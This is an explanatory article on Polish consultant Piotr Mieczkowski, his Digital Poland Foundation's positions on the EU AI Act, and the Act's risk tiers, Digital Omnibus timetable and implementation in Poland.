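# Piotr Mieczkowski on the EU AI Act and its implementation in Poland

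## Who is Piotr Mieczkowski, and what does the AI Act require?

Piotr Mieczkowski is a Polish technology-policy consultant and the managing director of the Digital Poland Foundation (Fundacja Digital Poland), a non-profit backed by large companies that promotes digital technology in Poland. He has also held office in several industry bodies that take positions on the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Poland's accompanying law dates from July 2026.

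Mieczkowski has said fairly little on record about the Act, and his fullest comments come from a single interview in spring 2024. The foundation and the associations around it have published much more, so anyone who wants to know his views has to distinguish his statements from theirs.

### Posts, clients and backers

Mieczkowski runs the foundation day to day, and Michał Boni, a former Polish minister for digitisation, chairs its management board. When the supervisory board reappointed Boni in June 2026, the Digital Poland Foundation (2026) listed Mieczkowski as managing director and one of seven board members.

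His foundation post is current as of mid-2026. His other posts are probably current too, but the evidence for them is older. The European AI Forum, a Brussels-based association of national AI organisations, elected him one of its two vice-presidents in summer 2025, according to its *EAIF newsletter* (2025). The same notice described him as a board member of KIGEiT, a Polish chamber of commerce for electronics and telecommunications. The forum still called him vice-president when it reported on a Berlin summit held on 18 November 2025. He also became president of AI Poland, a section of KIGEiT that more than 40 organisations founded in June 2025, as the Digital Poland Foundation (2025) announced at the time.

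Before and alongside this, he worked mostly in telecoms. Infoshare's *Piotr Mieczkowski*, his speaker biography for a Polish technology conference, credits him with more than 20 years in telecoms, media and technology. His past employers include the operators Orange Polska and Polkomtel, the broadcaster Cyfrowy Polsat, the consultancy EY and the state research-funding agency NCBiR. He has completed more than 35 projects for clients such as Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone, Telenor and Saudi Arabia's main operator. He has also worked for the telecoms regulators of Poland, Hungary, Georgia, Latvia and Lithuania, and for the Polish digital ministry. An older Infoshare biography lists him as an expert to the government's committee on digitisation.

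Some of those ties continue in his present work. The founding members of AI Poland include Orange Polska, T-Mobile Polska, Netia and Cyfrowy Polsat, all past employers or clients of his. Another founding member is a firm called Piotr Mieczkowski TMT, which suggests that he still had his own consulting practice in mid-2025.

The foundation lists the companies that support it, but not the amounts they give. In July 2025 the Digital Poland Foundation (2025) thanked nine founders for their support: the law firm Baker McKenzie, Fujitsu, Motorola, the drug maker Polpharma, the software firm Symfonia, the publisher Ringier Axel Springer Polska, T-Mobile Polska, TVN Warner Bros. Discovery and Visa. A year earlier the Digital Poland Foundation (2024) had also named Lenovo and the mobile operator Play among its founders and partners. According to the Digital Poland Foundation's *Foundation structure*,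 executives of these companies sit on a council that meets four times a year, and each of them sponsors one or more initiatives. *Foundation structure* also lists four of the seven management board members under the name of a founding company.

AI development is not the main business of most of these backers. The AI Act will often apply to a payment network, a drug maker or a phone company as a user of other firms' systems, and such companies have an interest in clear guidance and light paperwork. This is a reason to read the foundation's papers as coming from an interested party, though it does not show that any founder dictated the foundation's position on the Act.

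### Whose position is it?

The Digital Poland Foundation's blog mixes Mieczkowski's own statements with work by the foundation and others. One entry quotes his comment to the newspaper *Dziennik Gazeta Prawna*, in which he argued that the lack of a single market and "national nationalisms" weaken Europe in the technology race. Another presents the foundation's policy brief on whether national regulators have the money and staff to enforce EU digital laws. He may or may not have written any of that brief. A third entry, even less directly tied to him, recommends a study of technical standards for the AI Act by German colleagues, with the European AI Forum as a "partner".

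Joint statements need the most care. In mid-2025 the German AI Association and the Forum issued a position paper with seven recommendations, including simpler and later regulatory deadlines, according to an earlier issue of the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025). A senior figure in the Forum is unlikely to disagree strongly with this, but the paper is evidence only of what the two associations agreed to ask for. The same applies to a 2021 joint statement that the foundation signed.

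The European AI Forum, the Digital Poland Foundation and AI Poland are linked, so they cannot independently corroborate one another. The European AI Forum (2025) lists the foundation as its Polish member, the foundation helped to found AI Poland, and the same managing director has held office in all three. Descriptions of the Forum's reach vary. Mieczkowski spoke in June 2025 of more than 2,200 AI start-ups from 12 countries, while the Forum itself claimed over 2,000 "AI entrepreneurs" that August. By June 2026 the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) put the figure at more than 3,000 companies, start-ups, research institutions and experts. The Forum has a formal channel into the Act's implementation as one of 174 members that the European Commission chose, from over 700 applicants, for an advisory forum on the law.

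The name is also easy to confuse. Związek Cyfrowa Polska is a separate trade association under a different president, Michał Kanownik, who still held the post when he spoke to the news site naTemat for *Polska liderem cyfrowej rewolucji w Europie* in September 2026. "Cyfrowa Polska" means "Digital Poland", and the association's English name is the Digital Poland Association. EEC Poland's *AI in Poland*, a conference speaker list, also gives the older abbreviation ZIPSEE and describes Kanownik as a representative of large makers and distributors of electrical and electronic equipment.

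The confusion matters because Kanownik's association, Cyfrowa Polska, sent the digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, a detailed letter on the Polish AI bill in 2025. Poland Insight's *The Technology Sector Welcomes AI Legislation but Highlights Inconsistencies and Risks* reports the letter in English and shortens the sender's name to "Digital Poland". The association objected that the new supervisor could order a firm to withdraw a system at once without a real chance of appeal, and that it could finance itself from the fines it imposed. The association also asked for rules on inspectors' qualifications and confidentiality, and seats for business and academia on the supervisory body. Neither Mieczkowski nor his foundation signed the letter.

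### What the Act asks of whom

The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk, which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* sets out the resulting tiers as a pyramid:

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Banned |
| High risk | Recruitment | Allowed if the system meets set requirements |
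| Limited risk | Chatbots | People must know that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No duties specific to the tier |

Most AI systems fall into the lowest risk level. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts product recommendations and AI in computer games there. The Act does not cover research and prototyping before release, or systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

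An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways, and which one applies now determines the deadline. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Annex I lists existing EU product-safety laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one. A lift's emergency control would be the kind of component lawmakers had in mind.

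The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission uses the example of a tool that screens CVs. The tool's developer has to manage risks throughout the product's life and make sure the training data are relevant and have been examined for bias. It has to write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and design the tool so that a person can oversee and override it. The tool must also be appropriately accurate and secure against cyberattacks. Before the sale, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For most Annex III systems, it may do this itself. After the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents.

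A bank that buys the tool to screen job applicants is a deployer and has fewer obligations than the developer. It must follow the developer's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs, and tell workers and applicants that it uses the system.

These requirements are rather abstract, and a firm can't tell from the word "appropriate" how accurate a CV screener has to be. Harmonised standards, which are voluntary European technical standards, are supposed to fill that gap. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). An authority that disagrees then has to show why. Without the standards, each firm has to interpret the law itself and hope that the authority agrees, which is a large part of why small companies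 care so much about whether the standards arrive on time.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of the data used to train them. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties.

Article 99 of the Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The cap is €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of most other duties, including the high-risk ones, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities false or misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies to large firms and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €1 billion that breaches a high-risk duty therefore risks a fine of up to €30 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €60,000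 for the same breach.

### Why an EU regulation still needs a Polish law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds firms in every member state directly. A directive, the other main type of EU law, requires national laws to implement it. A Polish developer of CV-screening software will therefore have the same duties under the Act as a Portuguese one, whatever the Polish parliament does.

The Act deliberately leaves parts of the enforcement of those duties to member states. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market and can order corrections or impose fines, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments where the Act requires an independent one. National law decides which office does this work, how it conducts inspections, how firms appeal and where the budget comes from. Each state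 must also set its own rules on penalties within the Act's limits and establish, alone or with other states, a regulatory sandbox where firms can test systems under supervision. Lawmakers can also use a national law of this kind to add duties beyond those in the Act.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the main enforcer at EU level and supervises general-purpose models. Amendments adopted in 2026 also gave it exclusive authority over AI systems built on such a model when the same corporate group develops both, and made it the supervisor for AI inside very large online platforms. National authorities still supervise most other systems, including the typical CV screener from a small developer.

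The deadline for naming these authorities was 2 August 2025, and many governments missed it. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum counted only five countries with a fully notified contact point around the time the amendments took effect in July 2026. Poland was not among them. Its new authority, KRiBSI, got its chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, on 18 September 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026).

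### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The part on AI became Regulation 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

In the preamble to European Parliament and Council's *Akt zbiorczy prawa cyfrowego dotyczący AI* (2026), the Polish text of the amendment, the lawmakers blamed late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. Both delays, they wrote, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The resulting dates, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out together with the older ones, are these:

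| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
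| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes, and for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new high-risk dates first among the changes for companies. They are probably the most important change for a Polish start-up selling hiring software, which gets 16 more months to comply. Makers of products covered by Annex I get 12 more months. High-risk systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

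The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's requirements. Companies originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, and now they have to take measures to support it. Some concessions for small firms, such as simplified technical documentation, now extend to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. The risk tiers and the core duties for high-risk systems remain, and FPF describes the amendments as a "targeted intervention". Criticism of the Act from 2021 or 2024 therefore still concerns largely the same obligations, but complaints made before July 2026 about its deadlines refer to a timetable that has since been replaced.

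## What did his foundation want changed in the risk-based approach?

The Digital Poland Foundation commented on the draft AI Act's risk rules in a joint response dated 6 August 2021. The European Commission had published its proposal that April. The response, the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), came from seven national organisations: the foundation, KI Bundesverband from Germany, Hub France IA, AI Austria, AI Cluster Bulgaria, AI4SI from Slovenia and CroAI from Croatia. The foundation also posted it on its blog. It is a joint position, not a statement of Mieczkowski's own views on the risk categories.

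Some of the demands would have lightened the duties on AI developers, while others would have made the law stricter. The lighter duties would mostly have helped start-ups, which the signatories set out to support. The strictest demand, a wider ban on biometric surveillance, would have fallen mainly on police forces and their suppliers. The final Act compares with the main demands as follows:

| Demand in 2021 | Direction | Result |
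|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of AI | Lighter | Partly met (Article 3) |
| Same rules for other techniques with the same effect | Stricter | Refused |
| More realistic data-quality rule | Lighter | Mostly met (Article 10) |
| Sandboxes without mandatory supervision | Lighter | Refused, with some concessions (Articles 57 to 63) |
| Wider ban on biometric surveillance | Stricter | Mostly refused (Articles 5 and 26) |
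| Equal sanctions and audits across the EU | Stricter | Partly met |
| Clearer risk categories, with industry guidelines | Clearer | Partly met, and late |

### What counts as AI

The signatories complained that almost any existing or future software could qualify as AI. The Commission's draft covered software built with any technique on an attached list, which included statistical methods and search as well as machine learning, so an ordinary sales forecast could arguably have counted.

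Legislators dropped the list. Under Article 3(1), which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, an AI system is a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The word "infers" narrows this definition the most. A payroll program that only applies tax rules typed in by a programmer does not infer in this sense, and recital 12 of the Act excludes such software.

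The definition's boundary is still vague, partly on purpose. In its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Commission told readers not to apply the definition mechanically, and cited the recital on leaving room for rapid technological change. The law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, concludes that the legislature wanted to commit only to "the absolute minimum". A tighter definition would have given firms with borderline products more certainty, but it might have gone out of date quickly.

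In the same paragraph, the signatories asked for the bans and high-risk duties to extend to "measures having equivalent effect", so that nobody could escape the rules by getting the same result without AI. If one recruiter ranks applicants with a fixed points formula in a spreadsheet and another uses a trained model, both may reject the same person unfairly, but the Act's high-risk duties apply only to the model.

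Legislators limited the Act to AI systems. The signatories' two requests are consistent if regulation should depend on risk, whatever the technique. But together they point towards a general law on automated decisions, a much bigger project than the Commission had proposed.

### Data quality and bias

The signatories got most of what they wanted on data. Article 10(3) of the draft required the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The signatories called this unrealistic, because even a representative data set can mislead and bias can arise from any data set. Other industry bodies had the same complaint, so it is hard to say how much the joint statement contributed to the change. A month later, for example, DOT Europe (2021), an association of internet companies, asked legislators to avoid "impractical provisions on training datasets".

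The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data to be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. A developer whose 100,000 CVs include a few mislabelled ones can still comply if it has done what it can to find and correct them. The Commission's plain-language summary above the article omits "to the best extent possible" and uses only the phrase "free of errors". The summary has no legal force, but a small firm that read nothing else would think it had to meet roughly the rule that the signatories objected to.

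The foundation also wanted the law to separate unwanted social bias from useful technical bias. A fault detector for turbine blades, for instance, may work better if its training data contain far more damaged blades than a real wind farm does. The final Article 10(2) comes close to this distinction by requiring developers to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

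The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment, then made such checks easier. A developer can't readily test whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to that minority, and EU law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, with the same safeguards.

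The signatories wanted public institutions to share data they already held with developers, subject to privacy law. Article 10 sets quality requirements for data but does not give anyone a right to obtain it.

### Sandboxes that start-ups could run themselves

According to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), supervised testing in regulatory sandboxes first appeared in British financial regulation in 2016. The 2021 signatories wanted a much looser model, in which start-ups would create their own sandboxes and follow a code of conduct, without supervisory authorities having to be involved. A firm would leave its sandbox once it had found "product-market fit", and would only then have to invest in full compliance.

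This was probably their most far-reaching demand. Product-market fit is the point at which a product has found enough customers who want it, and a firm usually learns that by offering the product to customers. Under this demand, a start-up could have screened real job applicants for months before anyone assessed its tool.

Legislators refused, and Article 3(55) defines a sandbox as a framework that a competent authority sets up, with testing "under regulatory supervision". According to the current text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the firm and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can suspend the tests if a significant risk can't be effectively reduced. The firm gets guidance and an exit report it can use in its later conformity assessment. Authorities may not fine it under the Act as long as it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good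 faith, but it remains liable for damage to third parties. This protection from fines would be hard to justify in a self-run sandbox, because no outsider could confirm that the firm had kept to its plan.

The signatories got more of what they wanted on access to sandboxes. The 2024 text of Article 58, in the European Commission's *Article 58*, makes sandboxes free for small firms apart from exceptional costs, gives authorities three months to answer an application, and calls for participation to have the same legal effect across the EU. The signatories had also asked for a report on each country's progress with its sandboxes, and Article 57 now requires authorities to publish annual reports or summaries of them. Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data for public-interest projects, and Articles 62 and 63 contain further help for small firms. The signatories also wanted active support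 with computing power, but neither Article 57 nor Article 58 entitles participants to any.

A start-up that would rather stay out of a sandbox can still test a high-risk system on the public under the rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. The firm must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, and if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the firm may treat the plan as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. Supervision is lighter than in a sandbox, but the authority can still reject the plan.

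It is less clear whether the official sandboxes will work well. Marcelin reports that researchers have found problems with their design, fragmentation and timing. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) also raises doubts about the authorities' capacity and whether sandboxes will attract enough providers. If few firms can join or want to, the signatories were right to worry about start-ups' room to experiment. That would be a much stronger reason to fund the sandboxes properly than to let firms supervise themselves.

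### Biometric surveillance

The signatories wanted a tougher law on biometric surveillance than the Commission did. The draft banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as live facial recognition on street cameras, but it allowed exceptions that the signatories called "worrisome". They wanted no exemptions for particular crimes. They also wanted the ban to cover public authorities and private actors working for them, any technology with an equivalent effect, and "post" identification, in which police later run recorded images through a database.

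The final Article 5 keeps the ban on real-time use by law enforcement, with exceptions. Police may still use such systems to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in listed serious crimes. The ban covers only use, so companies may still put these systems on the market, as WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out.

Post identification stayed legal, with conditions. Article 26(10), as published in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires police who search for a particular suspect to get authorisation within 48 hours from a court or another authority whose decision a court can review. They don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. They could therefore compare a robber's face on a shop camera with a database, but they could not scan footage of a peaceful march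 to learn who attended. They also may not take a decision that harms someone solely because the system found a match.

The Act gave the signatories part of what they wanted on private actors. Its definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police, so the ban also covers security contractors working for them. It doesn't cover a shop that scans customers for its own purposes, though data protection law may still prevent this.

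Slides from 2021 in the files of the Council of the European Union describe the bans as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation". The joint statement, by contrast, warned of indiscriminate mass surveillance and a threat to democratic societies, which put its signatories closer to civil society than industry lobbies usually are. In November 2021, 115 civil society organisations called on the EU to put fundamental rights first in the Act, as Statewatch's *Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* reported. Poland's Panoptykon Foundation helped draft their appeal.

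Legislators did extend Article 5 in other ways. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the final Act bans more practices than the proposal did, and stresses the role of EU data protection bodies and civil society groups in defending fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* now lists nine banned practices, including untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition at work or school, and sorting people by biometric data to infer their religion or political opinions. The joint statement had not asked for these bans, so they are weak evidence that it influenced Article 5.

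### Equal enforcement

Article 26(10) lets member states pass stricter laws on post identification. A government that agreed with the signatories could therefore ban the practice, but the rules would then differ from country to country. The signatories disliked such differences elsewhere in the law, where they wanted no country to gain from lower sanctions or easier audits.

The Act sets common maximum fines but no common minimum, so a lenient national authority could still attract business. The Digital Omnibus reduced this problem somewhat by strengthening the Commission's AI Office, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes. But a typical start-up with a hiring tool still answers to a national authority, so the change makes little difference to it.

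### Where the high-risk guidelines stand

The signatories welcomed the risk-based approach but complained that the categories lacked clear definitions and that small firms would struggle to place their products without industry-specific guidelines. They wanted developers to help write those guidelines. Bitkom (2021), the German digital industry association, had also welcomed the approach and asked for more precision two days earlier.

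Legislators responded by requiring the Commission, in Article 6(5), to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed the original deadline of February 2026, as Duball (2026) recounts in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. On 19 May it published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), which has separate parts on general principles, regulated products and the sensitive uses in Annex III.

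The draft may disappoint firms that wanted the categories to be narrower as well as clearer. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in Annex III areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. It adds that the draft covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed.

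Lawmakers have since conceded that one of the categories was unclear. In the preamble to the Omnibus, they wrote that providers could not tell from the old definition whether their system was a "safety component" of a product. The new definition depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only shortens the wait for a lift should now fall outside it. The final guidelines will have to reflect this change.

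Comments on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than first planned. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading.

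Classifying a system is also only a firm's first step. The general part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. Most of the harmonised standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission has also drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must carry out. The Commission is taking comments on the template until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The duties for Annex III systems begin less than eleven months after that deadline.

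## Does he think the AI Act holds European firms back?

Mieczkowski seems to think the Act holds European firms back only slightly. In spring 2024 he told the news agency Newseria that it "will not significantly slow down business", and he was more worried that national governments would add rules of their own. A year later he also blamed Europe's lag on scarce risk capital. He does not appear to have publicly changed his view of the Act.

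### The 2024 argument

The fullest English text of the interview is Poland Insight's *Europe is failing to catch up with the USA and China* (2024). A shorter version, WBJ's *Europe Fails to Catch Up with the US and China* (2024), appeared on 13 April 2024, so he gave the interview by then, more than three months before the Act entered into force. He was making a forecast about a law that no firm yet had to follow. His reasoning went roughly like this:

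1. The Act will probably ban some uses of algorithms, mainly in biometrics, but it won't slow most businesses much.
2. National legislators and regulators may add duties that are not in the Act. He said that colleagues in France, Spain, Germany and Scandinavia had the same fear.
3. Firms would then face different rules in each country and lose the scale that a single digital market offers.
4. Without that scale, Europe can't catch up with the United States and China.

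He therefore advised national governments to "stick to the provisions of the regulation itself". He thought regulation could do harm, and remarked that China had weakened a little after regulating its own AI market. He also gave reasons for Europe's lag that are unrelated to AI rules: the US invests far more, and European companies fail to commercialise European researchers' discoveries.

Mieczkowski thought Europe's best chances lay in industry, cars and energy. He believed the EU had an advantage in autonomous vehicles and in managing renewable power. He was less sure about cars, because heavily subsidised Chinese electric models were already entering the European market.

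### One hiring tool in three countries

Suppose a Polish start-up sells CV-screening software to employers in Poland, Germany and Spain. The Act's requirements for the software are the same in all three countries, so the start-up needs one risk-management process, one set of technical documentation and one conformity assessment, and has one deadline, 2 December 2027. Its customers also have the same duties under the Act in each country, such as telling applicants that they use the tool.

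The supervisor and the employment law are different in each country:

| Country | Main AI supervisor | An employment rule that affects the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | KRiBSI | Employers may demand only certain kinds of personal data from applicants (Labour Code, Article 22¹) |
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Works councils must approve guidelines for selecting staff, even when AI helps to write them (Works Constitution Act, section 95) |
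| Spain | AESIA | Employers must tell staff representatives the rules behind algorithms that affect hiring (Workers' Statute, Article 64) |

Each supervisor follows its own country's procedure for inspections and appeals. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, from the think tank interface, notes that the Act gives governments "significant discretion" over these structures. The start-up could end up answering three sets of questions about the same product. The American Chamber of Commerce in Poland warned of up to 27 parallel investigations if companies could not send one notification to all the authorities, according to *Tabela uwag*, a table on gov.pl of comments submitted to the Polish government.

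Mieczkowski's fear looks exaggerated for requirements on the product itself, because the Act already limits what governments can add. Its first recital rules out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation", so Poland could hardly require the start-up to get a second, Polish certificate before selling its tool there.

Hiring is a harder case because Article 2(11) lets governments keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. The employment rules in the table also predate the Act, so they would remain even if every government followed his advice exactly.

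The European AI Forum evidently did not consider the matter settled either. In an unsigned statement from October 2025, *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)*, it asked the EU to treat the Act as a "maximum-harmonisation instrument", meaning a law that national rules may not exceed. Mieczkowski was one of the Forum's vice-presidents at the time. The Forum also wanted a single lead authority for companies that operate across borders, as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already provides.

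These differences would probably cost the start-up less than the Act's common requirements, at least at first. The Forum estimates, without giving a source, that preparing a high-risk system for compliance can take tens of thousands of euros. Explaining the tool to a Spanish works council should be much cheaper. But the start-up pays most of the common cost once, while each new country adds another supervisor and another employment law. Mieczkowski's argument is therefore stronger for a firm that wants to sell in 20 countries than for one that sells in three.

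### Money as well as rules

Even with identical rules everywhere, the start-up might not find the money to expand. Mieczkowski made this point in April 2025, in remarks to the newspaper *Dziennik Gazeta Prawna* that the Digital Poland Foundation summarised. According to the summary, funding in Europe has come mainly from banks, and start-ups are "unbankable" because they have no cash flow and no assets to pledge as collateral. It also recommends investing pension savings in private equity and venture capital funds and creating a plan to commercialise AI.

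It also blames fragmentation, but in a much broader sense than in 2024. Europe has more than 70 telecoms operators, while the US and China have only a few large ones, and national loyalties hinder cooperation in defence. Its positive example is Airbus. The telecoms comparison calls for some caution because large operators have long wanted more freedom to merge, and several have hired Mieczkowski or supported his foundation.

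The summary does not mention the AI Act. This fits the view that the Act is not the main problem, but it also weakens the last step of the 2024 argument. If risk capital is so scarce, applying the Act uniformly would remove only one of several obstacles, and perhaps a small one.

The American experience supports this. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, while most of the US has no such rule, and American AI companies still lead. Uneven rules are a nuisance, but a company with plenty of capital and a huge home market can evidently cope with them.

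### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

Mieczkowski does not seem to have commented on the Digital Omnibus in his own name, so there is no direct evidence of whether the Act's troubled implementation changed his mind. Two bodies in which he has held office did take positions. KIGEiT, the electronics and telecoms chamber, told the Polish digital ministry that high-risk systems needed longer deadlines, according to the ministry's *Podsumowanie wyników konsultacji*. The ministry lists 13 participants in that consultation, not including the Digital Poland Foundation.

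In an October 2025 statement, a month before the Commission proposed a delay, the European AI Forum asked for one of at least 12 to 24 months. It also wanted the EU to remove or clarify the duty to promote AI literacy, to presume that a system complies once it successfully leaves a regulatory sandbox, and to let start-ups correct a first mistake before paying a fine.

Much of this concerns the burdens of EU law itself, which Mieczkowski had expected to be light. The Forum complained of vague terms in the Act and of paperwork that overlaps with the GDPR. It also warned that firms in sectors such as cars and machinery might have to document the same product twice, under the Act and under older safety laws. Those sectors include the ones where he had seen Europe's best chances. He may well have agreed with all of it by then, but the paper is unsigned, so we can't tell from it whether he did.

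The Forum's strongest argument concerned the late harmonised standards. It cited unnamed "previous studies" for the claim that firms need at least 12 months to implement them. These likely include the German study that the Forum had supported and the Digital Poland Foundation had recommended. If so, the estimate is not fully independent, because companies that want more time worked on that study alongside universities. Still, lawmakers took a similar view, blaming late standards for the postponement.

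If the 12-month estimate is right, the new timetable is already too tight for the hiring start-up. Its duties begin on 2 December 2027, so it needed finished standards by 2 December 2026, and most were still in development in October. The start-up can work from drafts, but it may then have to redo some of the work. The Forum had asked for early access to near-final drafts.

Late standards are a problem for Mieczkowski's forecast because they can slow a company down even if no national government adds anything to the Act.

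### Those who find the Act too heavy or too weak

Other business groups in Poland blame the Act much more directly. In comments published by gov.pl, the industry association AI Chamber told the government that the law was excessively restrictive and treated AI primarily as a threat. It wanted an unconditional two-year postponement of all provisions that did not yet apply. Jakub Turowski, Meta's public policy director for Central and Eastern Europe, attributed Europe's lag largely to "regulatory overload" in Poland Insight's *AI as a Test of Europe’s Competitiveness* (2026).

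There are fewer independent opinions here than names on the list. The Polish Chamber of Commerce's general comment on the Omnibus follows Meta's almost point by point. In its *open letter on the digital omnibus proposal*, ZPP, a Polish employers' organisation, demands a two-year delay in nearly the same words as AI Chamber.

The timing also weakens their argument. Europe was already behind in spring 2024, before the Act was in force, and the high-risk duties have still not begun. So far the Act can have slowed most firms only through its early provisions and worry about the later ones. Meta has more reason to complain than a hiring start-up because it builds general-purpose models, and the rules for those have applied since August 2025. Turowski's argument is more plausible as a complaint about all EU digital law, including data protection, but then it is less relevant to the AI Act.

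Civil society groups have the opposite objection. The Panoptykon Foundation opposed the Commission's plan to end registration for systems in sensitive areas when their providers consider them not to be high-risk. Under that plan, the start-up could decide that its CV tool performed only a narrow procedural task, and the authorities might learn of the tool only after a complaint or an incident.

*Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), a paper from the European civil liberties network Liberties, rejected the calls for a postponement "out of hand". The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) argued in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* that the package had weakened the Act before it was fully in place, and counted Poland among the governments that favoured deregulation. But in April 2026 the Polish Senate's EU affairs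 committee wrote, in an opinion published by the Council of the European Union, that the Act's aims of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights "remain valid".

Mieczkowski's 2024 position is closer to that of the Act's defenders than AI Chamber's or Meta's is, since he expected companies to cope with the Act. But he doesn't really answer Panoptykon, because he asked whether the rules would be the same everywhere, and a uniform law can still protect people badly. If the Act does, his advice would also discourage national governments from filling the gap.

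### What Polish firms and the public think

Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk duties cost Polish companies, but there is some evidence of what the companies expect. Centralny Ośrodek Informatyki's *Piaskownice regulacyjne w obszarze AI* (2026), a study by a state IT centre, draws on a February 2026 online survey of 229 respondents from firms and 11 interviews in March.

The researchers recruited mainly through the digital ministry's social media and a working group on AI, and warn that the sample is not representative. Nearly half of the respondents came from IT, and 37 percent came from companies with at least 250 employees. The respondents probably knew more about the Act than most Polish businesspeople do.

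The 197 respondents who had heard of the Act gave these opinions, with the rest undecided:

| The AI Act will ... | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| ensure safe and ethical use of data | 57% | 19% |
| increase trust and transparency | 50% | 21% |
| create excessive costs and bureaucracy | 49% | 23% |
| limit innovation | 41% | 31% |
| have positive effects on the market | 31% | 27% |
| even out conditions of competition in the EU | 26% | 41% |

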